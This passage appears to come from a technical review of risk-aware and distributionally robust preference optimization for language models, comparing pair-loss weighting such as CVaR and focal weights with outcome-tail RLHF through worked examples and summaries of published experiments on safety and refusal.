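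The classification result is closer to DPO. The logistic loss approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit, so Zhai and colleagues study the parameters' direction. They prove that linear models converge to the same direction, the one that maximizes the smallest margin, for any example weights that converge to positive values. CVaR gives some examples zero weight, so this theorem doesn't directly cover it.

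The theorem applies exactly to one simple kind of policy. In a log-linear policy, the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ is a fixed list of features. The normalising constants cancel in the margin, which leaves

m = β(θ − θ_ref) · (φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)).

DPO then trains a linear classifier on the difference between the two responses' features in each pair. The theorem requires these differences to be linearly independent, so the same comparison cannot appear twice with opposite labels.

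Two unrelated comparisons, one with weight 1 and the other with weight 4, show why weights matter less as training goes on. Both margins start at 0. Under continuous gradient descent, in suitable units, the margin m of a comparison with weight w satisfies e^m + m = wt + 1 after time t.

| Training time t | Margin, weight 1 | Margin, weight 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.31 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 8.29 | 1.2 |
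| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 15.2 | 1.1 |

The ratio approaches 1, so the weights stop affecting the direction of the parameters. The difference approaches log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 1, the dispreferred response in the more heavily weighted comparison is therefore four times less likely, relative to the preferred one, than in the other comparison. Both dispreferred responses are already extremely unlikely by then, so the difference has little practical effect.

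Zhai and colleagues could not extend the classification result to wide networks trained without a penalty, because the linear approximation breaks down as the parameters grow. They show that, with a penalty and a very low training error, the weighted network classifies inputs the same way as the max-margin model, except where the max-margin model's margin is small. Like Hu and colleagues' result, this determines the ranking but not the probabilities.

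### Why preference tuning rarely reaches this limit

Developers usually make only a few passes over a preference dataset, with a small learning rate and some constraint on how far the policy moves, so most margins are still small when training stops. This is the case in the first row of the table, where the weights have a large effect. Noisy labels make the loss approach zero more slowly, and opposite labels on the same comparison prevent it from reaching zero. A large model can still memorise a wrong label on a comparison that appears only once, but this usually takes longer than learning a pattern that many pairs share. The zero-error results are therefore best read as describing a limit. They suggest that the effect of the weights will fade if training continues long enough.

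Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes long training. They note that reweighting can beat ordinary training on some easy tasks if training stops early, but they also cite comparisons on realistic data in which reweighting with early stopping brought no significant improvement. So if training stops early, the weights can change the model but may not improve it.

Tests on preference data are scarce. The most relevant runs come from Horwitz and colleagues, who also trained policies with fixed weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for safe, low-severity, medium-severity and high-severity examples. They present this as risk over groups, but the weights act on the training prompts and don't change the preference probabilities. By their own analysis, such weights shouldn't change the equilibrium.

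In practice, the weighted policies did better than the risk-neutral ones on the severe and mild unsafe prompts, but they were less consistent than the policies trained with risk over opponents. Some of the effect may come from the sampler, which put at least four examples from each severity group in every batch. The result still suggests that ten passes were too few for a model of this size to reach the point where weights stop mattering. This is evidence about weighting by severity, because the weights did not depend on how badly the model fitted a pair.

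Liu and colleagues' FocalPO experiments weighted each pair by how well the model fit it, and mild reweighting raised the win rate by several points over plain DPO. But those weights also depend on the recorded label, so they could have changed the optimum as well as the path training took towards it.

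## Why low loss on every pair does not limit the probability of bad responses

After preference training, a policy that ranks every pair in the dataset correctly can still write bad responses often. This is true whatever weights the training used, because the pair loss puts no limit on the probability of responses that appear in no pair.

### Two policies with the same pair loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and D. A and B are acceptable, and the dataset compares them. D is harmful and appears in no comparison. The reference policy assigns probability 45 per cent to A, 45 per cent to B and 10 per cent to D, and β is 1.

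| | A | B | D | Margin of A over B | Pair loss if A wins | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| First policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Second policy | 6% | 3% | 91% | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.81 |

Both trained policies write A twice as often as B, so both have a margin of log 2. Multiplying the probabilities of A and B by the same constant c adds β log c to each implicit reward, which cancels in the margin. D can therefore have any probability below 100 per cent without changing the pair loss.

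No weighting of the pairs can distinguish these policies. The CVaR, KL and focal rules compute their weights from the pair losses, which are the same for both policies, and a weight chosen any other way multiplies the same loss in both cases. More comparisons between A and B wouldn't help either. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that each pair has two unknown probabilities but fitting it supplies only one equation, so both probabilities can approach zero and still satisfy that equation.

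The earlier example with the catastrophic response C avoided this problem because its comparisons linked all the responses that existed. A real prompt has far more possible responses than the two recorded ones. If a policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The two recorded responses therefore have almost none of the policy's probability, so nearly everything it writes is unlisted, like D.

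### What the KL penalty was supposed to do

A defender of DPO can reply that its loss comes from an objective with a KL penalty, whose exact solution does determine D's probability:

π(D) = π_ref(D) · exp(r(D)/β) / Z.

If all unlisted responses have the same reward, their probabilities relative to each other stay the same as in the reference policy, and D's probability changes only through the normalising constant Z. The second policy is absurd by this standard because it is optimal only if D's reward is 4.2 higher than A's. The first policy is optimal if D's reward is between those of A and B.

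This is right about the objective, but training on pairs doesn't enforce it. No comparison involves D, so the data contain no direct information about r(D). D appears in the derivation of DPO only through Z, which cancels when the loss subtracts one implicit reward from the other.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the listed responses. If some unlisted response has a learned reward at least as high as those of the listed responses, then at the optimum of the weaker objective every listed response has at most 1/e, or 37 per cent, of its reference probability. In the example, A and B would together keep at most 33 per cent of the probability, and D would get at least 67 per cent. Training may not reach this optimum.

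Small errors in the implicit rewards can also give a high probability to a response the data don't cover. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) consider a reference policy that never writes D and a trained policy whose implicit rewards for A and B are slightly too low. If both are too low by 0.1, D receives about 10 per cent of the probability at β = 1 and 63 per cent at β = 0.1. In both cases the KL divergence from the reference is infinite, although the rewards are nearly correct on every response the data cover.

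One way to make the loss depend on absolute probabilities is to extend its penalty to every possible response. Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into a part that uses the labels and a part that penalises departure from the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes the penalty only on the listed pairs, but it needs no labels, so it could cover all responses. With the full penalty, all unlisted responses have the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability, preferred responses have a higher ratio and dispreferred ones a lower ratio. The first policy meets this condition, with ratios of 1.33 for the preferred A, 1 for the unlisted D and 0.67 for the dispreferred B. The second fails it, because D's ratio is 9.1 and A's is 0.13.

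Nobody can compute a penalty over every possible response, so the practical method treats all unlisted responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the listed ones. This controls the total probability of the unlisted responses but not how that total is divided among them, so D could still become more likely as harmless unlisted responses become less likely.

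Pipano and colleagues instead replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance. With β = 1, their loss assigns the first policy a margin of 0.82 and the second a margin of 25.5. If B wins a third of the comparisons, the second margin is far too large, and the second policy's loss is much higher. But if the dataset has only one label, in favour of A, the larger margin fits better. In their experiments with Llama-3-8B on summaries, the method reduced how much the probabilities of the listed responses fell.

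### When fitting the pairs gives the intended policy

Low pair loss doesn't even ensure that the better of two listed responses is the more likely one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods share a goal only under an assumption that the usual derivation leaves unstated: in every pair, the policy that is optimal for RLHF must make the preferred response more likely than the dispreferred one. For a reward gap Δr, that policy satisfies

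log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) = log(π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)) + Δr/β.

The assumption fails when the reference policy favours the worse response strongly enough. If the reference writes B ten times as often as A, and A's reward is 0.69 higher, then at β = 1 the optimal policy writes B five times as often as A. Its margin is still 0.69 and its loss on a label for A is still 0.41, as in the table, because the margin measures only how far the policy has moved towards A since training began.

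For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that the assumption failed on 45.5 per cent of pairs. The reward term Δr/β averaged 0.20, while the reference's log probability ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7. These ratios are large partly because responses differ in length and every extra token lowers a response's probability. The 45.5 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the model prefers bad answers nearly half the time.

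The claim that DPO and RLHF diverge also needs a qualification, part of which is in the paper's appendix. The algebra behind DPO holds whether or not the assumption does. The two methods diverge because Yang and colleagues treat DPO's best margin as infinite, which is correct when each pair has one label. With enough labels to reveal the true win rate, DPO's best margin is the reward gap, and both methods reach the same ratio of A to B. Whether the developer wants that ratio then depends on whether the assumption holds.

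Correct ratios give a correct policy only if the comparisons for each prompt also link its responses into one connected network. Yang and colleagues expect datasets with reasonable coverage to meet this condition. But a single comparison is enough to connect A and B while leaving D out, and the comparisons can fix D's probability only if the network includes D.

Their remedy adds a required margin to each pair, which is larger when the reference policy makes the two responses unlikely. When they tested it on reference policies they had deliberately trained on rejected responses, it achieved length-controlled win rates of 24 to 28 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15 to 17 for DPO. The new loss still depends on the policy only through the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it would give the two policies in the table equal losses.

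### Where the probability goes

A language model can't set the probability of each response separately, so what it learns from A and B also affects D. This could help the developer. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the preference pairs covered only half of the responses. DPO made the best response more likely even though no pair included it, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. When the responses shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered responses without any information about their quality.

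Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence that this generalisation can go badly wrong. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, they studied likelihood displacement, in which the preferred responses become less likely on average even as the preference loss falls. They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses. In their simplest experiment, which used one prompt and one-word answers, they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability moved to "Yes".

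Their explanation relies on the vector that a model stores for each output token. Training on a pair raises or lowers each token's score according to how well its vector aligns with the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. Suppose for simplicity that each vector is a single number measuring agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is 0.5, so the scores change in proportion to 0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". The score of "No" falls less than that of "Never", as the label requires, but the score of "Yes" rises.

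Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. Because the models already refused most requests, over 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

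This is nearly a direct counterexample to the premise, because the models became less safe on the same prompts whose pairs they were learning to rank. But Razin and colleagues measured how often the models complied, not how harmful the answers were, and they didn't test pair weighting. Two similar refusals may be hard to rank, so giving extra weight to the worst-fitted pairs could make the displacement worse.

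Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similarly the model represented the two responses internally. When they kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar responses, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred responses directly also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. In a test on a general chat dataset in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, win rates were lower after discarding half the pairs than after discarding a tenth, which suggests that this kind of filter can reduce quality.

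Later work confirms the displacement but doesn't show that it always leads to harm. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the two responses in each pair declined steadily under DPO. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the lost probability can move to other undesirable responses, particularly those that were already likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a supervised term largely suppressed the decline, though the paper didn't test training without it.

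The results of DPO varied widely in two small safety projects. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models in Hausa on preference pairs, each with a refusal and a compliant answer. After DPO, the models still refused every harmful test prompt and wrongly refused only 11 per cent of harmless ones. But 94 to 95 per cent of the refusals were low quality, which the paper attributes to a loss that rewards relative preference and gives no incentive for fluent Hausa. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO on a Portuguese model with about a billion parameters. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests, including one that used the model's own harmful answers as the dispreferred responses.

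### Sampling and scoring the unlisted response

RLHF draws responses from the current policy, so D appears in training as soon as it becomes common. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves that every policy RLHF can produce from a preference dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't produce some of the policies that minimise it.

Sampling from the policy helps even when the responses are not scored. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO and estimated it from the policy's own unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this cut the divergence from the reference from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44 to 50 per cent. In the example, such a penalty would count against the second policy because D has become much more common than under the reference. It would also count against a policy that made a harmless response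 much more common.

Outcome-tail training also scores the responses it samples. Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 0.69 and B a score of 0. The table shows D's probability under the best policy when the reward model correctly scores D as very bad and when it wrongly scores D as excellent.

| Score given to D | D under ordinary RLHF | D under outcome-tail aversion, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.14% | 0.0015% |
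| 4.9 | 91% | 99.9% |

With the correct score, ordinary RLHF and outcome-tail aversion both make D rare, but outcome-tail aversion makes it about 90 times rarer. With the wrong score, ordinary RLHF produces the second policy from the start of this section. Outcome-tail aversion does even worse, because when D scores highest, writing almost nothing else is the surest way to raise the worst half of the scores.

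Such errors are plausible because a reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO can only extrapolate to D. Limiting the scores reduces the damage. Song and colleagues prove that if learned rewards stay between −R and R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. In the example, capping the scores at 1 would hold D's probability to 17 per cent under ordinary RLHF and 15 per cent under outcome-tail aversion, both above its initial 10 per cent.

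Sampling also misses very rare responses. If D starts at one in a million, training may never draw it, and it then contributes nothing to the outcome-tail gradient. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites proofs that learning from new samples faces the same barrier as learning from fixed data when the starting policy is unlikely to produce the best response even once. A very bad response that is equally rare is just as hard to find. Outcome-tail training can still correct D if it becomes common enough to appear in the samples and the reward model scores it as bad, whereas the pair loss stays the same however common D becomes.

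## When weighting the worst-fitted pairs does reduce bad outcomes

Pair-tail weighting is most useful when a model fits most of its data well by getting a small, dangerous part of it wrong. If only a few pairs involve harmful requests, a model can fail on all of them and still have a low average loss. The CVaR bound covers any large enough group of pairs, whether or not the group is labeled, which helps a developer who can't list all the ways a model might go wrong.

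A bound on pair loss leads to safer behaviour only under four conditions. The labels must be mostly right, or the extra weight goes to mislabelled pairs. The model must be unable to fit every pair at once, because otherwise unweighted training would eventually fit the harmful cases too. Those cases must be among the badly fitted pairs. And the responses that matter must appear in the data, since the pair loss doesn't constrain responses outside the data.

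### One parameter for every prompt

Suppose a policy can only comply or refuse, and a single parameter θ sets its probability of complying with any prompt to σ(θ). The reference policy complies half the time and β is 1, so the margin is θ on pairs where judges preferred compliance and −θ where they preferred refusal. In 90 per cent of the pairs, the prompt is ordinary and judges always prefer compliance, while in the other 10 per cent it is harmful and they always prefer refusal.

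The average loss is

0.9 · log(1 + e^(−θ)) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^θ),

which is lowest when σ(θ) = 0.9, or θ = log 9 = 2.20. The policy then complies with 90 per cent of all requests, harmful ones included. Its loss on the harmful pairs is 2.30, but its average loss is only 0.33.

With CVaR at α = 0.2, the harmful pairs have the higher loss whenever θ is positive, so they all enter the tail and ordinary pairs fill the other half. This even split pulls θ down to zero. If θ went below zero, ordinary pairs would fill the whole tail and pull θ back up. Training therefore settles at θ = 0, and compliance with harmful requests falls from 90 to 50 per cent.

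This is a large improvement over plain DPO, but the policy also refuses half of the ordinary requests. The reference policy started at the same 50 per cent. If the reference had complied 30 per cent of the time, plain DPO would have raised that to 79 per cent and CVaR would have left it at 30. Pair-tail weighting stops training from making this policy more dangerous, but it can't make it safer than the reference, and a smaller α gives the same result.

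### How the gain shrinks

Suppose some labels on the ordinary pairs are wrong and favour refusal. The table shows compliance with harmful requests under three kinds of training.

| Wrong labels among ordinary pairs | Average loss | KL weights, τ = 1 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 81% | 67% | 50% |
| 20% | 72% | 62% | 50% |
| 40% | 54% | 52% | 50% |

With 20 per cent of these labels wrong, the advantage of CVaR over plain DPO drops from 40 points to 22. The errors push the shared parameter towards refusal, which makes plain DPO more cautious. Much of the extra weight is also wasted, because even at an error rate of 10 per cent, nearly half of the labels that favour refusal are mistakes.

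The same errors do more damage if the model can tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones. If it has a separate parameter for each kind and 10 per cent of the ordinary labels are still wrong, plain DPO complies with 90 per cent of ordinary requests and, with enough training, almost no harmful ones. CVaR at α = 0.2 complies with only 55 per cent of ordinary requests, because the wrong labels shrink the margin on those requests. Any compliance rate up to 45 per cent on harmful prompts gives the same CVaR, and training in small steps would stop near the top of that range. Pair-tail weighting therefore goes from helping to hurting once the model has enough capacity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

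The mix of data can also reverse the result. In a dataset built for safety training, harmful prompts might supply 90 per cent of the pairs and ordinary prompts the other 10. A model trained by plain DPO with one shared parameter would then comply with 10 per cent of harmful requests. The ordinary pairs would be the worst fitted, so CVaR at α = 0.2 would raise that figure to 50 per cent.

The example meets the last condition only because the policy has no third option. A real model could open with a refusal and then give the dangerous instructions anyway, and the dataset may contain no such response.

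### Experiments with shifted preferences and prompts

Most of the evidence for robust preference training comes from tests in which something changes between training and evaluation. Three papers cover the main types of these tests.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* changes the preferences. Its KL version uses the exponential weights described earlier. Its Wasserstein version penalises the model when small changes to the input would change the loss a lot, instead of weighting pairs.

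In one test, GPT-2 learned from preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, and the evaluation gradually shifted the reward towards anger. Plain DPO did best near the training mix and got worse as the mix changed, while both robust versions stayed stable. In another test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on equal mixtures of two quality scores, and both robust versions beat DPO on five scores, including honesty and helpfulness. These scores are averages, so they don't measure how bad the worst responses were.

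The paper's largest gains are on a public leaderboard of general abilities. With Llama-3.1-8B, the KL version raised accuracy on hard maths problems from 3 per cent under DPO to as much as 24 per cent, and instruction following from 62 to as much as 75. But accuracy on multistep reasoning stories fell from 44 to between 34 and 36.

The DPO baseline in that comparison looks weak. When *TPO* trained the same model with ordinary DPO, the model scored 19.5 per cent on the maths problems and 75.4 on instruction following, about the same as the KL version. The two papers used different training data and numbers of passes, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but much of the apparent gain may come from a poorly trained DPO baseline.

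The theory behind the robust versions assumes a form of the coverage condition. The pairs must carry information about every direction in which responses can differ, even after the adversary has reweighted them. Halving the bound on the error in the learned parameters takes 16 times as much data for the robust versions, compared with 4 times for plain DPO, although a better proof might narrow the difference.

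*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* trains on up to 400,000 items from a general feedback collection and tests on other benchmarks, so the prompts change between training and testing. The paper describes the method as protection against new prompts, but the code weights individual labelled pairs, so a pair can also gain weight because its label is wrong. An adversary limited to total variation ρ moves a share ρ of the batch's weight from the best-fitted pairs to the single worst-fitted one. In a batch of 16 with ρ = 0.2, that pair's share rises from 6 to 26 per cent.

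The table shows how often reward models built on Gemma-2B ranked the better of two responses higher on RewardBench, with standard errors over five runs in brackets.

| Shift allowed, ρ | All categories | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 (0.4) | 81.0 (0.2) | 66.8 (1.8) |
| 0.2 | 72.9 (0.5) | 80.9 (0.3) | 71.4 (1.6) |
| 0.4 | 61.0 (4.0) | 71.2 (2.8) | 52.1 (7.3) |
| 1.0 | 46.4 (8.7) | 48.2 (9.2) | 44.7 (10.9) |

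Mild weighting may improve reasoning but does not change safety, and strong weighting makes both much worse. At ρ = 0.4, the average reasoning score over five runs is well below the standard model's, although the paper highlights a 23-point gain on one set of maths problems from a single run.

The DPO version did somewhat better. Its ranking accuracy on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, rose from 61.1 to 64.4 per cent at ρ = 0.4. On HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it rose from 69.2 to 70.6 at ρ = 0.8 and then dropped to 64.5 at ρ = 1. Accuracy also improved on the training distribution, so part of the gain may come from faster learning rather than robustness to new prompts.

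The safety results for DPO are mixed. At ρ = 1, the policy ranked the right response higher in 51 per cent of one set of cases that call for refusal, up from 33 per cent. On another set, about dangerous requests, the figure fell from 6 per cent to 4 per cent. All of these scores measure which of two given responses the policy assigns the higher probability, not how often it writes a harmful one.

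*TPO* changes groups, prompts and preferences, separately and then together. It uses the same emotion data, sorted into six clusters. Training gives more weight to clusters with high loss, perturbs the prompts' internal representations, and limits each margin in case the label is wrong. The next table shows ranking accuracy on the worst cluster for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Training | Group mix changes | All three change |
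|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Group weighting only | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| Prompt perturbation only | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Full method | 81.7% | 79.9% |

Group weighting, the part closest to pair-tail weighting, achieved almost nothing by itself, even when the change was in the group mix. Most of the improvement came from perturbing the prompts. Group weighting also barely changed the worst-cluster score for Llama-3.2-1B in these two tests. The clusters are based on text similarity, so the worst cluster may contain nothing harmful, and the main tests don't measure harm in sampled responses.

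These papers give some evidence that robust training helps when conditions change, but almost none about harmful outputs. The clearest gains in the third paper come from something other than weighting the pairs.

### Weighting by severity

One fix is to weight pairs by how bad their responses are. In the one-parameter example, giving every harmful pair s times the weight of an ordinary pair changes compliance to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1s). A weight of 9 gives 50 per cent, the same as CVaR at α = 0.2. A weight of 81 gives 10 per cent, which CVaR can't reach at any α.

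Severity weights don't amplify wrong labels on ordinary pairs, because those pairs keep a weight of 1 however badly the model fits them. Wrong labels on harmful pairs have a larger effect. With a weight of 81, mislabelling 5 per cent of the harmful pairs raises compliance from 10 to 14.5 per cent. Someone also has to score severity. If the model can't distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones, the weights don't change that, so in this example 10 per cent compliance means refusing nine ordinary requests in ten.

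If the model can fit every pair, severity weights mainly change how fast it learns, as the invariance results imply. The modest benefit Horwitz and colleagues found from such weights may therefore depend on stopping training early.

*Beyond Seeing* (2026), a paper on models that describe images and sometimes describe things that aren't there, gives two ways to include severity in the loss. One subtracts an amount that grows with severity from the margin, so a pair with a severe error needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. If the amount and the margin are both 2, the gradient factor is 0.5, compared with 0.12 in plain DPO. The model keeps learning from a severe pair that it already ranks correctly, whereas misfit weighting drops such pairs.

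The other way is to multiply the log probability ratio of the dispreferred response by a severity score w. If both responses become less likely by the same factor, the normal margin stays the same, but with w above 1 the margin grows. Take the two policies from the previous section, which wrote the unlisted harmful response D 10 per cent and 91 per cent of the time. Plain DPO gave them equal losses. With w = 2, the loss is 0.29 for the safer policy and 0.03 for the dangerous one, so training would favour moving probability to D. With w below 1, the safer policy has the lower loss. A severity score can therefore increase the probability of responses outside the data, depending on its scale.

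### Setting aside suspected errors

Another fix is to discard the worst-fitted pairs as probable mistakes and weight the worst-fitted of the rest. Zhai and colleagues showed that this can make worst-case training work for an ordinary classifier, but the method assumes that mislabeled examples have higher losses than rare but correctly labeled ones.

That assumption fails in the one-parameter example. With 10 per cent of ordinary labels wrong, mislabelled pairs make up 9 per cent of the data and harmful pairs make up 10 per cent. Both groups favour refusal, so the model gives them the same loss. Under CVaR at α = 0.2, discarding the worst-fitted 10 per cent of pairs leaves harmful compliance at 50 per cent. Discarding 15 per cent raises it to 76 per cent, and discarding 19 per cent removes every label that favours refusal, so the policy learns to comply with everything. If all the labels were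 correct, discarding only 10 per cent would have the same effect.

Dr. DPO takes a milder approach, keeping the suspect pairs but giving them less weight. In *TPO*'s comparison using Llama-3.2-1B with no shift, accuracy on the worst cluster was 81.0 per cent for Dr. DPO and 86.2 per cent for plain DPO. With the smaller Qwen model, Dr. DPO did better, at 81.4 per cent against 77.8. Giving hard pairs less weight can evidently hurt or help the worst group, even on the same data.

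The paper also reports experiments in which some training labels are flipped on purpose. When the flips are random, the best method is one designed to correct for random flips. A cleverer attack flips the labels on the pairs with the largest reward gaps. Dr. DPO does well against this attack at low flip rates, and the three-part method does better than the other methods at higher rates. The attack matters for safety because a comparison between a safe answer and a dangerous one often has a large reward gap. Once an attacker flips that label, a good model fits the pair very badly, and pair-tail weighting would concentrate on it.

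Separating errors from rare but correct labels requires information beyond the loss. For example, a second annotator could recheck the highest-loss pairs, starting with those that involve possible harm. Only pairs whose labels the annotator confirmed would get extra weight.

### Using pair weights to train the reward model

Outcome-tail training depends on a reward model that scores bad responses correctly, and developers usually fit reward models with the same pair loss. Weighting the worst-fitted pairs can therefore help when fitting the reward model, even if it is a poor way to train the policy directly.

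Suppose the reward model in the example also has a single parameter, so it learns the same reward gap between complying and refusing for every prompt. The policy then trains on that reward with outcome-tail aversion at α = 0.2 and β = 1.

| Training of the reward model | Reward for complying, relative to refusing | Compliance of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | +2.20 | 99.998% |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
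| Harmful pairs weighted 81 times | −2.20 | 0.002% |

Outcome-tail aversion magnifies whatever the reward model has learned. With the reward model from average training, it produces a more dangerous policy than plain DPO, because the tail consists of refusals, which have the lowest scores. Weighting the pairs changes the outcome completely. The last policy is safe but useless, since it refuses almost everything. A good policy needs a reward model that can distinguish the prompts, and the weights make sure it learns the difference from a small number of harmful pairs.

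The size of the reward gap matters as well as its direction. In outcome-tail training, the push against a response grows with its distance below the threshold. But the pair loss is only 0.02 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8, so ordinary training hardly distinguishes a bad response from a catastrophic one. Misfit weighting makes this worse by dropping both the pair with the bad response and the pair with the catastrophic one. A margin that grows with severity, as in *Beyond Seeing*, would push the reward model to give the catastrophic response a lower reward.

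The closest test of the two methods together is in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. It trains the reward model with more weight on the worst-fitted pairs, then samples a response to each prompt from the current policy and gives more weight to prompts whose responses score lowest after the KL penalty. This second stage weights prompts, so a rare terrible response to an otherwise easy prompt still has little effect on average. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs stayed between 38.5 and 41.2 per cent at every setting, compared with 40.0 for standard training. The experiment used only 5,000 training items and changed both stages together, so it provides little evidence about whether better pair weights lead to a safer policy.

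Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, apply the adversary to the policy's own responses in a different way. Their policy takes an instruction such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful", and training normally draws these percentages from a fixed distribution. Their method, MAESTRO, samples responses under many percentages, scores them, and shifts training towards the mixes with the lowest weighted rewards. They report the best trade-offs between objectives on most of their tasks, with the largest gains on mixes that a fixed distribution leaves undertrained. The adversary works much as in pair-tail weighting, but it uses the policy's current responses, so the mixes it emphasises change as the policy improves. It still averages over the responses to each mix, so it doesn't target rare failures.

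Outcome-tail training could also supply better pairs. It samples some responses that the original dataset never covered, and human judges could compare these with safe answers. Judges would need to see both the lowest-scoring samples and high-scoring responses that have suddenly become common, because the reward model may wrongly score a harmful response as excellent. Adding these comparisons, with extra weight on the severe ones, would train the next reward model directly on the responses that the policy has started to write.

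## Which tail published methods act on, and which they measured

A method described as "risk-aware" or "robust" may act on the tail of pair losses, the tail of outcomes or neither. A reader can classify it by checking what is random in its objective, which distribution that is drawn from and what is scored. The reader has to check the experiments separately, because they may measure a different quantity from the one the method acts on.

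The table below includes two papers not yet introduced. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents RSA, which adds a safety objective to Ra-DPO, the variant of DPO that measures risk over single tokens. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) trains an agent from comparisons while an adversary flips some labels.

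| Method | What is random | Which distribution supplies it | What is scored | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust DPO, KL version | a preference pair | the training dataset | pair loss | average quality scores, benchmark accuracy |
| FocalPO | a preference pair | the training dataset | the model's probability for the label | win rates |
| Ra-DPO | a token | the reference policy | drift from the reference policy | reward accuracy, divergence, win rates |
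| RSA | a token | the policy after helpfulness training | drift from that policy | win rates, harmlessness scores |
| Preference games with risk over opponents | a rival response | the opponent's policy | the chance of beating it | win rates on the worst prompts |
| RA-RLHF | a prompt and a response | a set of prompts, then the trained policy | a classifier's score | mean score on the harshest prompts |
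| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning | a response to a given prompt | the trained policy | reward minus a drift term | mean of the lowest scores among 64 responses per prompt |
| Ni and Lai | a complete run of the agent | the trained policy | estimated reward | shortfall in CVaR, in simulation |

Of the methods above, only the last three act on the tail of outcomes. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) does too, because it lets users set targets for chosen quantiles of the reward distribution of a model's outputs. Unlike CVaR, a quantile target does not limit how bad the responses below it are.

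*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* guards against changes in preferences, which differ between regions and groups and shift over time. The word "robust" is therefore misleading to a reader who expects it to mean fewer bad outputs. "Risk-aware" is harder to interpret, and Ra-DPO is the clearest example.

### Ra-DPO measures drift

Ra-DPO starts from the two recorded responses in a preference pair. At each position in a response, the reference policy gives a probability to every possible next token z. The method scores each token by

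log(π_ref(z) / π(z)),

which is high when training has made the token much rarer. The average of this score over tokens from the reference is a KL divergence. Ra-DPO replaces the average with a risk measure such as CVaR and adds up the results over all positions in the response. Call this total D(y). The loss for a pair is then

−log σ(m − c · β · [D(y⁻) − D(y⁺)]),

where m is the usual margin and c sets the strength of the risk term. Training therefore raises the margin and reduces drift along the dispreferred response. In one version, the code treats D(y⁺) as a constant. In the other, training can also lower the loss by increasing the drift along the preferred response.

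No term in this loss measures harm. Suppose at some position the reference policy writes a harmless token 99 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 1 per cent of the time. The table compares a policy that has nearly stopped writing the dangerous token with one that writes it ten times as often as the reference.

| Policy | Dangerous token | Mean of the score | CVaR of the score, highest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
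| Reference | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Safer | 0.01% | 0.04 | 4.61 |
| More dangerous | 10% | 0.07 | 0.10 |

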